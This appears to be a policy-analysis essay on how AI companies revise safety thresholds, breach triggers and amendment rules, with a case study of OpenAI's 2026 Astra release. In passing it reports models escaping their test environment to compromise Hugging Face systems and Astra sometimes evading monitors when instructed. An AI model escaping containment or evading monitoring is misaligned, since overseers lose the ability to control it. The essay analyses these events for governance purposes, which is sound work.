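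It is harder to say whether the July edit delayed the finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Version 3.4 had taken effect a week before that date. A company in this position should assess the same models under both the old and new wordings and publish both results.

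METR's wider assessment shows why the reference period belongs in the frozen record. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's report that the threshold already looked crossed. She may be right, but METR's reference period differs from the one in version 3.0 and may also differ from the fastest unaided stretch in version 3.4. The estimate's range also extends well above and below two.

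"Aggregate capabilities" also needs a definition. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not in the same way on a fourth, for which it had limited data. The choice of models also matters. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A company that picked its index and list of models after seeing the results could get a figure above or below a threshold of two.

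Anthropic's website presented the April edit as a clearer definition that did not significantly change the substance. The changelog inside the policy is more accurate. It broadly agrees with the website but adds that the edit involved "some substantive changes" to reflect the company's intent.

Other promises depend on this threshold. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report covering that model if the public version is significantly redacted. The same term sets the scope of Anthropic's promises to delay development when it is clearly ahead or when competitors have strong safety measures. A small edit to the threshold's definition therefore changes when all of these promises apply.

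### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, in version 3.3, and explained only that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". The old text covered a model that could significantly help a team, for example a moderately resourced one backed by experts, to make or obtain and use a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. The new text covers a model that can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting the leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred.

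The threshold is looser in one respect, because replacing a specialist is a higher bar than giving significant help. The damage test is tighter, because harm comparable to COVID-19 now suffices. Dropping the word "obtain" and focusing on new designs narrows the threshold, though a separate threshold covers existing kinds of weapon. The change in the team could loosen or tighten the threshold, because a richer team needs less from the model, but Anthropic now has in mind recent PhD graduates rather than a team with experts behind it.

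One clearly good addition is a footnote's suggestion to judge what the team could "otherwise" do as if it had only the best AI models of 2023. This keeps the baseline from rising as ordinary models improve, much as OpenAI's reference to the tools of 2021 does.

Whether the threshold became looser overall depends on which models are likely to appear. A model that gives experts a great deal of help without replacing them could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Only the new threshold would cover a model that replaces a specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19. The company could have listed a few such cases and said whether each one crosses the old threshold and the new one.

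### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also uses a fixed reference year, 2024, for its self-improvement category. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers in 2024. The Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a full generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

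The fixed year makes later versions easier to compare, but the threshold is open to criticism on other grounds. Nobody has defined the output of the imaginary engineer, so the High level is hard to test. The second route to Critical gives very late warning. In OpenAI's example, a fifth of the time is four weeks, so a company that waited three months to confirm the pace would have produced about three more generations of models by then. This route is also much harder to reach than Anthropic's doubling. A company whose research was running at four times its 2024 speed would not meet it, and would reach Critical only if someone decided that its research agent was superhuman.

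### Converting a worn-out test

Tests go out of date quickly. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *METR Time Horizons* describes a revised suite that added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that their update again added much longer tasks, and that METR's original chart had shown the length of task models could complete doubling every four months. At that rate, the length would quadruple in eight months.

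When a company replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions on the same model with the same effort. This bridge test lets the company convert the threshold to the new version.

Suppose a company promised to act if a model scored 20 on a test, then replaced the test. One model scores 24 on the old test and 18 on the new one, so its old score is 24 ÷ 18, or about 1.33, times its new score. If the company keeps the threshold at 20, that equals 20 × 1.33, or about 26.7, on the old scale, which is 33 percent looser. The company can truthfully say that its threshold is still 20, even though the model that exceeded it on the old test no longer does on the new one. To keep the threshold equally strict, the company should set it at 20 ÷ 1.33, or 15, on the new test.

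This calculation assumes that the ratio found at scores of 24 and 18 also holds near the threshold, which it may not. If an earlier model scored 12 on the old test and 6 on the new one, a straight line through both models' results would put the old threshold of 20 at 14 on the new test rather than 15. A company should therefore bridge with several models, including some on each side of the threshold, and use the lower figure if the results disagree.

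There is good evidence that ratios can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a benchmark may rank models correctly without showing how many times better one is than another. If so, the 33 percent in the example describes scores, not danger. The conversion still helps, because it only has to find the new score that matches the old threshold.

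ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, while one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A threshold in hours therefore needs a conversion between the old and new scoring whenever the scoring changes, even if the published trend looks the same.

The company has to run the bridge before models get nearly everything right on the old test, because after that a model's score no longer shows how far past the threshold it is. New tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Companies cannot yet leave the design to their models either. Newsroom America reported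 that METR asked models to devise new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A bridge needs only one extra run of a test that already exists, so it adds little to the cost of a new test.

### Rating changes in wording

Descriptive thresholds have no scores to convert, so people have to judge whether each change makes the threshold stricter or looser. They will judge more fairly if they do not know which text came first, because suspicion of the company, or trust in it, may otherwise bias them.

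Independent raters can compare the two passages in random order, without seeing version numbers, dates or the company's explanation. They say which text would require the company to act sooner, or answer that the two are equal or that they cannot tell. Then they apply each text to a few hypothetical models. For Anthropic's research threshold, one case might be steady progress that would have slowed sharply without AI, and another might be a doubling of researchers' productivity that speeds up progress by only 30 percent. The first case would probably cross the threshold in version 3.1 but not in version 3.4.

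The company should publish every rater's answers, not just the average. If raters split evenly on an edit, the company should not call it a clarification. Raters should also always compare the first version with the latest, because several small changes can each look neutral and still add up. A few decoy pairs, some identical and some deliberately loosened, would show whether the raters were reading carefully.

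The blinding will be imperfect because specialists who follow AI policy will recognise Anthropic's sentences, and people who don't follow it may miss a technical point. A reasonable compromise might be to use contract lawyers or safety engineers from other industries, with a technical adviser to answer questions. The method needs a trial before anyone relies on it, and a company could start by testing it on its own old revisions.

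### The objection that fixed tests are too rigid

Anthropic tried fixed tests and lists of controls, then moved away from both. In 2024 it argued that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. In its current policy, Anthropic calls specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to set out the argument a developer must make about the risk.

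This is a strong objection to making a company obey its first test forever, but a frozen record doesn't require that. A test written in 2023 may overlook a route to a weapon that someone discovers in 2026, and a safety team that spends time on obsolete questions has less time for useful ones. With a frozen record, testers can adopt a better test immediately, provided they run the old one beside it once and publish the conversion. If the old test measured the wrong thing, the company can say so and retire it, and the record will show what the company gave up.

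One of Anthropic's safeguards already combines a fixed reference with a flexible method. The company promises to maintain classifier guards, which filter user requests and model outputs, that are "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It may replace the filters completely, but the originals remain the minimum standard. To make that promise checkable, Anthropic would need to keep the original filters, or at least their results against a stored set of attacks.

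The preference for arguments over lists also has a drawback, because two safety arguments written a year apart can both sound convincing even if the second requires much less. A list of controls written at the start would at least let a reader ask why one had been removed.

### Easy first thresholds

If a company knows that outsiders will always judge it against its first threshold, it has a reason to set that threshold so high that no model will reach it soon. Weapons programmes rarely inflated their first cost estimates, because low estimates win funding, but an AI company has no comparable reason to choose a strict threshold.

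A frozen record cannot make a weak threshold strong, but it can show the weakness early. On the first day, the company should publish its best existing model's score. If the threshold is 20, a model that scores 3 can improve much more before reaching it than a model that scores 17. The larger gap doesn't prove bad faith, since the ability may really be far off, but critics can use the threshold's stated purpose to argue that it would be reached too late.

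The company can also add lower thresholds with milder consequences. Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible for AI research. These would give outsiders results to check long before a model approached the main threshold, and a company that set only one distant threshold would have to explain why.

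## Setting breach triggers and their consequences

A threshold protects people only if someone has to act when a model reaches it. A breach trigger specifies in advance what counts as a breach, how early the company gives warning, how long it may take to decide, who decides, and what happens if nobody decides. OpenAI's 2025 framework names the decision-makers and provides a fast track for urgent cases, but it sets no maximum number of days between a worrying test result and a decision.

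### Three events that need separate triggers

A model may reach a threshold, a safeguard may be late or weaker than promised, or the commitment itself may drift from its original wording. These call for different responses, so one clause about "material breaches" would not handle them well. Reaching a threshold is nobody's fault, and a company that treats it as a failure gives its testers a reason not to detect it. Falling short on a safeguard is a failure, though sometimes an excusable one. Drift can happen even when no model is dangerous, as when Google DeepMind replaced its testing intervals with a promise to test regularly.

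The table gives one possible design. The time limits are suggestions that a company would have to adjust to its own tests and staffing.

| | Model reaches a threshold | Safeguard is late or weak | Commitment drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning level | The model could cross before the safeguards are ready | Work is behind schedule, or test results are close to the promised minimum | Any edit that loosens the text |
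| Breach level | The company cannot rule out a crossing | The safeguard is missing when the model needs it, or falls below the minimum | The new text is much looser than the first |
| Deadline for a decision | Two days | One day for a failure in use, a week for a missed date | Before the edit takes effect |
| Decision-maker | The officer in charge of the framework | The head of security or safeguards | The board |
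| Default if nobody acts | Pause the activities that need the safeguard | Restrict the access that the safeguard protects | The old text stays in force |

A company should set its warning level low enough to leave time to build the safeguards before its models cross the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 on some test, scores rise by 2 points a month, and the safeguards take five months to build. Scores will rise by 10 points in that time, so the warning level is 10. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the warning level falls to zero, and the company should already be building. A company that keeps its old warning level while its models improve faster will get the warning too late.

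Scores also jump when a company tests one model and then a much better one. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cyber capability, and within days of testing Astra it was considering the Critical level. Tests on partly trained versions give earlier warning. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can choose to assess such a version if it forecasts a severe risk during development. It also promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some protections before a model reaches a threshold.

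A company can always meet a safeguard deadline tied to an event, such as "before external deployment", by postponing the event. It misses the deadline if it deploys without the safeguards, or if it defines deployment so narrowly that a large preview doesn't count. Postponing deployment doesn't help with security controls that are due during development, because they are overdue from the time the model exists until they are in place.

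A safeguard can also fail after launch, and outsiders will struggle to prove this unless the company has promised a minimum result. Suppose it promises that its filters will stop at least 95 percent of a stored set of attacks. A result below 97 percent could oblige it to start repairs, and one below 95 percent to restrict access. OpenAI's rule is vaguer. If the company finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it sets no deadline for the review and no limit on the model's use in the meantime.

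Some lapses deserve only a public note. If Anthropic had been required to halt work over its three-day delay in 2024, it would have had an even stronger reason to loosen the deadline. Withdrawing a model without notice can also hurt customers who depend on it, so a restriction should cover the dangerous uses first.

Drift leaves the most time for a decision, because the company chooses when to edit its policy. For a numerical threshold, the company could set the breach level at 20 percent looser than the original, after converting results between the old and new tests. For a threshold in words, a breach could mean that most independent raters judge the new text looser than the first version. Dropping a subject, as Anthropic did with cyberattacks, should automatically count as a breach. If nobody completes the required review, the old text stays in force, which does little harm unless that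 text is badly mistaken.

The drift trigger also needs a way to switch off. Otherwise, a company that has loosened a threshold by 33 percent for good reasons would be in breach forever, and people would learn to ignore the trigger. Once a review has accepted the change, the company can keep reporting the full 33 percent but should need another review only when it loosens the threshold again.

A fairly junior person on duty should be able to pause an activity, because a mistaken pause delays work by hours or days. The decision to resume should go to someone more senior who has read the evidence. OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves both decisions to the company's leadership.

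### If nobody decides

Whether work stops or continues by default after a breach matters most when the people in charge are busy, divided or reluctant to sign anything. If work continues, an employee who is worried about a model has to persuade an executive to stop a project that hundreds of colleagues are trying to finish. Stopping by default instead requires the people who want to continue to assemble the evidence and find someone to sign it. They usually know the most about the model, so more of what the company knows gets written down.

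OpenAI already uses a default pause on a small scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing, and pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule has a short deadline, named teams and a clear default, but it depends on people to carry out the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

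Stopping work on a whole model by default is much harder. Since 2009, the law on weapons programmes has presumed termination after a critical breach, but officials have usually signed a certification and the programme has continued. An AI executive facing a delayed launch would probably sign too. The signature would still leave a record that others could check later, but the default would probably stop few projects.

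If crossing a threshold would force an expensive stop, a company has a reason to test less thoroughly. It also has a reason not to declare a crossing, as Williams and Freund said of Anthropic's old pause commitment.

A halt can also delay safety work. When OpenAI moved research into more secure environments in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work first so that it could resume soonest. A rule that stopped everything until every control was ready would have delayed some of the research most likely to help.

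The most common objection to stopping by default is that competitors will carry on, which was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pause commitment. OpenAI's 2025 framework says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A company that commits to stopping by default could attach the same conditions, which would let it continue under real competitive pressure as long as it announced the decision publicly.

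On balance, stopping is the better default as long as the stop is narrow. It should cover only the activity that the missing safeguard was meant to protect, such as public release or tests with internet access, while repairs and supervised safety research continue. It should be strictest where nobody can undo a mistake. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall published weights. Certifications should also expire, perhaps after 90 days, so that a signature for one version of a model does not cover its successors.

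### When a crossing is uncertain

Test results rarely show clearly whether a threshold has been crossed. Suppose the test with a threshold of 20 has a margin of error of 3 points either way. If the rule requires proof of a crossing, the company has to act only when the score is above 23, because only then is the whole range above 20. If the rule applies whenever the company cannot rule out a crossing, it has to act at a score of 17, when the high end of the range reaches 20. With scores rising by 2 points a month, this precautionary rule takes effect three months earlier. It also lowers the warning level from 10 to 7.

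The two rules also give companies different incentives. With a worse test, accurate only to within 6 points, the proof rule would not take effect until the score passed 26, while the precautionary rule would take effect at 14. A company can therefore delay the proof rule by testing badly, but it has to test well to delay the precautionary rule.

Taken literally, though, the precautionary rule would apply to every model, because nobody can rule out anything completely. The company has to say beforehand how much doubt triggers the rule, and the right amount depends on what a pause costs and what it might prevent. Suppose a month's pause costs $300 million, and a model over the threshold, if left unprotected for that month, would have a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage, a scale OpenAI counts as severe harm. If the model has certainly crossed the threshold, the expected damage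 is $2 billion, so the pause is worth its cost whenever the chance of a crossing is above 15 percent.

Those figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the company pays for the pause, while other people would suffer most of the damage. So a company that decides how much doubt should trigger a pause after seeing the test results will tend to choose a level that lets it continue.

Anthropic took the precautionary approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed its weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it released Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. Because those protections were ready, Anthropic could take this precaution without withholding the model. The insider exclusion it had just adopted may have made the protections easier to prepare.

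Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently nine months later, in February 2026. It conceded that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work required assessments "more subjective than we would like", but it did not treat the threshold as crossed. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk because it had separately promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

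That promise is a useful kind of trigger because it is easier to tell whether a new model is better than an old one than whether it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic therefore had to write the report while the harder question was still unanswered. However, a company can meet such a promise by describing a risk without reducing it.

A precautionary finding should also come with a follow-up date. Once the extra protections are in place, a company has little reason to find out whether the model really crossed the threshold, and outsiders never learn whether the threshold was in the right place.

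### Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had a similar doubt about Astra, but it had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it specified safeguards for that level, and it had not yet done so. Its 2025 framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development and before release, but the appendix on safeguards covered only High models. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

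The events began that summer, when other OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately when each remaining type of work could resume.

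On the night of 6 August, after several days of testing Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It said so publicly the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

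On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. Some work on Astra already met the new requirements and continued, but a significant amount was still waiting. OpenAI also said it would change the Preparedness Framework because it needed an approach that went beyond the current one.

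OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The company released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, and planned to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The release came 27 days after the first announcement.

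### Did the trigger work?

There is a good case that it did. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure whether Astra was Critical. If it had waited until it was satisfied that Astra was, it would have acted 25 days later, two days before the release. If it had required strict proof, it might have waited even longer, because the evidence was mixed. OpenAI's experts saw Astra succeed against well-protected software. Irregular, an outside security company, saw a large improvement over the previous model but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so people could have argued for months about whether Astra had reached it.

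OpenAI also now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them internally, and then to go through a period of restricted use before wider access.

It is less clear how much of the delay the trigger caused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause alongside the finding on Astra and said the framework had committed the company to pause. It also reported that OpenAI had called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI said in its post of 1 September that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen its training infrastructure.

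The dates support that account. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as already finished, so it probably began by about 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios also reports that an OpenAI employee said at a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The trigger is more clearly responsible for the restrictions on Astra itself, namely the work OpenAI paused from 7 August and the extra monitoring. Nobody outside the company can tell how long these restrictions delayed the release, because the planned date was not public.

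A less favourable reading, which the record strongly supports, is that OpenAI decided what counted as adequate only after the model had arrived. OpenAI had no published standard for Critical safeguards on 6 August, and it defined its new security requirements over the following weeks. In its post of 1 September, it said that safeguards at this level must stop malicious users and must detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without permission. It announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough.

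OpenAI supported this judgement with test results but did not say what results it had required. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a reader cannot tell whether 85 percent would have stopped the release. Under the 2025 framework, staff are supposed to identify how effective each safeguard must be, so OpenAI may have set a threshold internally. It published only a summary of its safeguards report, partly to avoid helping attackers.

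OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that its model Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over the reasoning it writes down, and when testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI counts monitoring among its three main safeguards, alongside alignment and security. It argued that alignment had improved, and Astra did violate safety restrictions less often in its tests. Better alignment may have made up for weaker monitoring, but if OpenAI had set a minimum for monitoring before it tested Astra, outsiders would know whether it had lowered that minimum for this model.

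None of this shows that the safeguards were weak. The controls OpenAI designed in August 2026 were probably better than any list it could have written in April 2025, because it had just learned from a real incident. It also accepted delays to valuable research and kept some smaller experimental training runs on hold even after the large one restarted.

However, the order of events kept the promise to halt from taking full effect. On 7 August OpenAI had not found that Astra was Critical, so it could pause only the work that fell short of its new requirements. By the time it announced the formal finding, it had already judged its safeguards sufficient. A company that controls the date of the finding can delay it until its safeguards are finished. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it did this, but a better rule would start the halt as soon as the company cannot rule out that a model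 has crossed the threshold.

Read literally, the promise also allows OpenAI to end the halt once it has specified a Critical standard, even if it has not yet met that standard. A separate rule requires sufficient safeguards during development, but OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient.

### Rules for restarting

OpenAI had specified when to stop but not what would allow it to resume, and it had time to fix this. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High for cyber capability. If reaching High had required it to publish a Critical standard within 90 days, that standard would have been due in May, more than two months before the doubt about Astra arose. Missing that deadline would itself have been a breach under the safeguard trigger.

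A company that cannot yet write a detailed standard can at least commit to a procedure. It could promise to publish the standard before judging any model against it, and then to wait two weeks so that outsiders can object. If OpenAI had published its standard on 1 September and then waited, Astra would have come out on 15 September at the earliest, 12 days later than it did. That delay matters in a competitive market, but it is modest for the first model at a company's highest level of danger.

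The rule should also name the post that makes each finding. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over who was doing this work at OpenAI. The Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, about a week before the finding on Astra. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, separate senior staff were responsible for biological and cyber risks. That may work well, but if the framework had named one post, outsiders would have known whom to hold responsible after the reorganisation.

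As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the framework it promised in August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would then stop by default, but OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. In November the company brought in its first embedded outside assessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed new models against the High and Critical levels.

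The 2025 text therefore seems to remain in force, including the promise to halt development until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard. OpenAI has not clearly said whether the controls it built for Astra are that standard. When the new framework appears, readers should compare its Critical safeguards with those OpenAI described in August and September 2026, which are the closest thing to an original baseline for that level.

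## Rules for amending a commitment and disclosing the change

A drafter also has to decide how a commitment may change, because even a strict breach trigger does little if the company can rewrite it the day before it would apply. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to change its Preparedness Framework, but the 2025 framework doesn't require it to show outsiders the new text before using it. The company could publish its Critical standard the same day it releases a model.

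### Present practice

OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to the framework, as it does on model releases. The company promises to review the framework at least once a year. Its fast track for urgent risks only speeds up the Safety Advisory Group's work on a risk report and does not cover edits to the framework.

Anthropic's rule is more demanding because its board must approve each change after consulting the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.4 of its policy also requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog.

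That rule allows zero days' notice, which seems to be what the public has had. On Anthropic's updates page, the entry for each of the seven revisions from October 2024 to May 2026 has the same date as the revision itself. The changelog entries also vary in quality. The entry for version 3.0, the rewrite that dropped the pause commitment, is two sentences long and refers readers to a summary elsewhere.

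The trustees have less say over changes to the policy than over some decisions made under it. Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of outside reviewers. It also needs approval from both the trustees and the board for a Risk Report if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. But the company would only have to consult the trustees to delete either requirement from the policy.

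Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework commits the company to reviewing it at least once a year, and sooner if the company has good reason to think it is no longer adequate. The framework sets no public notice period.

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules with a stricter set that a drafter could choose. The time limits in the last column are suggestions.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 | A stricter rule |
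|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Board, after consulting the trustees | Chief executive or a designate | Board and trustees for any loosening |
| Notice | Publication by the effective date | No rule | 30 days for any loosening |
| Public comment | No rule | No rule | During the notice period, with published replies |
| Models already in testing | No rule | No rule | The old text still applies |
| Emergency edits | No rule | No rule | Allowed, but they lapse after 60 days |

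### Notice and comment

A company needs to wait only when it loosens a commitment. If it finds a gap in its safeguards, it should be able to close the gap the same day, so one officer could have the power to tighten the text alone, and the board could confirm or cancel the edit later. Loosening the text should require the consent of people who do not report to the chief executive.

Companies and their critics will disagree about which edits loosen a commitment. A simple rule is to treat every edit as a loosening unless independent raters, comparing the two texts blind, judge that it is not. The raters could clear a spelling correction in minutes.

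Anthropic's experience is a good argument for public comment. After it released version 3.0 in February 2026, readers pointed out the ambiguity in its threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic fixed the wording 37 days later. If it had published a draft and waited a month, the same readers would probably have found the problem before the threshold took effect.

Comment periods have drawbacks. Few people know enough to judge a technical threshold, an organised campaign can bury the useful comments, and a company can ignore all of them. Published replies help a little with the last problem, because people can check later whether an objection the company dismissed was right. Rivals could also infer from a notice that a company has a model close to a threshold. The company can still publish the proposed wording while keeping the model's details confidential.

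The delay would usually do little harm. Anthropic made four revisions between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Version 3.2 gave the trustees more power, so it could have taken effect immediately. Anthropic stated no reason why the other three could not have waited 30 days. A company can also run the notice periods for several edits at the same time.

Notice of a proposed amendment has to include the new wording. When OpenAI announced in August that it would change its framework, it gave more warning than companies usually do, but the announcement didn't include a draft, so nobody could tell whether the new rules were weaker.

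### Models already in testing

Companies have sometimes changed their rules just before applying them. OpenAI published its 2025 framework the day before it released o3, and Anthropic's insider exclusion took effect eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. If a commitment barred a company from loosening the rules for a model already in testing, the company would judge that model by the rules in force when testing began, plus any later edits that made them stricter.

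The ban on loosening a commitment during testing has to apply to each model separately. A large developer nearly always has some model in testing, so a company-wide ban would amount to a permanent one. If each model stays under the version in force when its testing began, a looser version can take effect on schedule and apply to the next model.

Suppose staff begin using a model on 1 April. The company gives notice of a looser threshold on 10 April, and the new text takes effect on 10 May. The old text would still govern that model's launch on 20 May, but the new text would govern a successor that staff first used on 15 May.

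The start of testing needs a careful definition. If it means the first formal evaluation, the company can postpone that evaluation until the looser text is in force. The start date is harder to manipulate if it is set by the earliest of several events, such as the end of the main training run, the first internal use and the first test for dangerous abilities. Fine-tuned versions should stay under the text that applied to the original model, or the company could rename the model and start again under the looser text.

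Sometimes a company will discover that the old text is mistaken while testing a model it covers. The board and trustees could then grant an exception for that model by name, provided the company publishes the model's results under both the old and new texts, so that the public knows it failed the old one.

### Emergency edits

Few emergencies call for a looser rule. The urgent steps OpenAI took in August 2026 were restrictions, which it could impose without amending anything. But if a framework required a company to send all its traffic through one monitoring system, and attackers found a way to steal data through that system, the company would have to break its own rule by switching the system off at once.

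An emergency edit can take effect immediately and lapse after 60 days. An edit made on 1 March would lapse on 30 April. To keep it, the company would have to start the ordinary 30-day notice by 31 March; otherwise the old text would return without a vote. The rule should forbid the company from declaring the same emergency again once the edit lapses, and from relying on the edit to release a new model. Without the second restriction, a company planning an April launch might invent an emergency in March to permit it.

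### Clauses about rivals

A company can also relax its duties without amending its framework if the framework already contains an exception that depends on what competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such clauses, but the two clauses work in opposite directions.

OpenAI starts with a strict rule but may relax it after rigorously confirming that a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then share information supporting its claim that its own safeguards are still stronger.

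Anthropic starts with a looser rule and tightens it in three situations:

- It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
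- A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

The difference between the companies matters most when evidence about rivals is unclear, because OpenAI then stays under its strict rule and Anthropic under its loose one. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether one of its situations applies. Its duty to match careful competitors also depends on evidence about all competitors, so a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from that duty.

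Anthropic used to have an exception more like OpenAI's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee giving personal views wrote that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But Williams and Freund found that the original warning, a 2023 clause, covered only an extreme emergency.

#### The case for such clauses

The collective-action argument starts from the combined risk that all developers impose on the public. Suppose one careful company adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and two careless rivals add 2 points each, for a total of roughly 4.5. The careful company stops for a year, and its customers and researchers move to the rivals. If each rival then adds 2.5 points, the total rises to 5 and the pause has increased the danger. If each rival adds only 2.1 points, the total falls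 to 4.2 and the pause has helped.

The argument therefore depends on how much risk the rivals add when the careful company stops, which nobody can measure well. The argument also gets weaker as the careful company's own models become more dangerous. If that company were adding 3 points instead of 0.5, the rivals would have to add another 3 between them before its pause increased the total risk.

The argument for a clause about rivals is stronger for misuse filters than for monitoring and containment. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, filters on an equally capable model will prevent less harm. But a rival's carelessness does not make a company's own model any less likely to escape its test environment or deceive its developers. OpenAI's clause nonetheless covers all the safeguards the company requires in a capability area.

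#### A race to the weakest

Critics can object that these clauses let the weakest developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose three developers' protections are rated 9, 7 and 4 out of 10. If the better two promise only to stay above the worst, both can drop to 5 without breaking their promise. The third developer then looks less bad by comparison, and if it cuts its protections to 3 to save money, the other two can drop to 4 and still keep their promise.

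OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent this. But OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and each small reduction can look harmless when the company compares it only with the one before.

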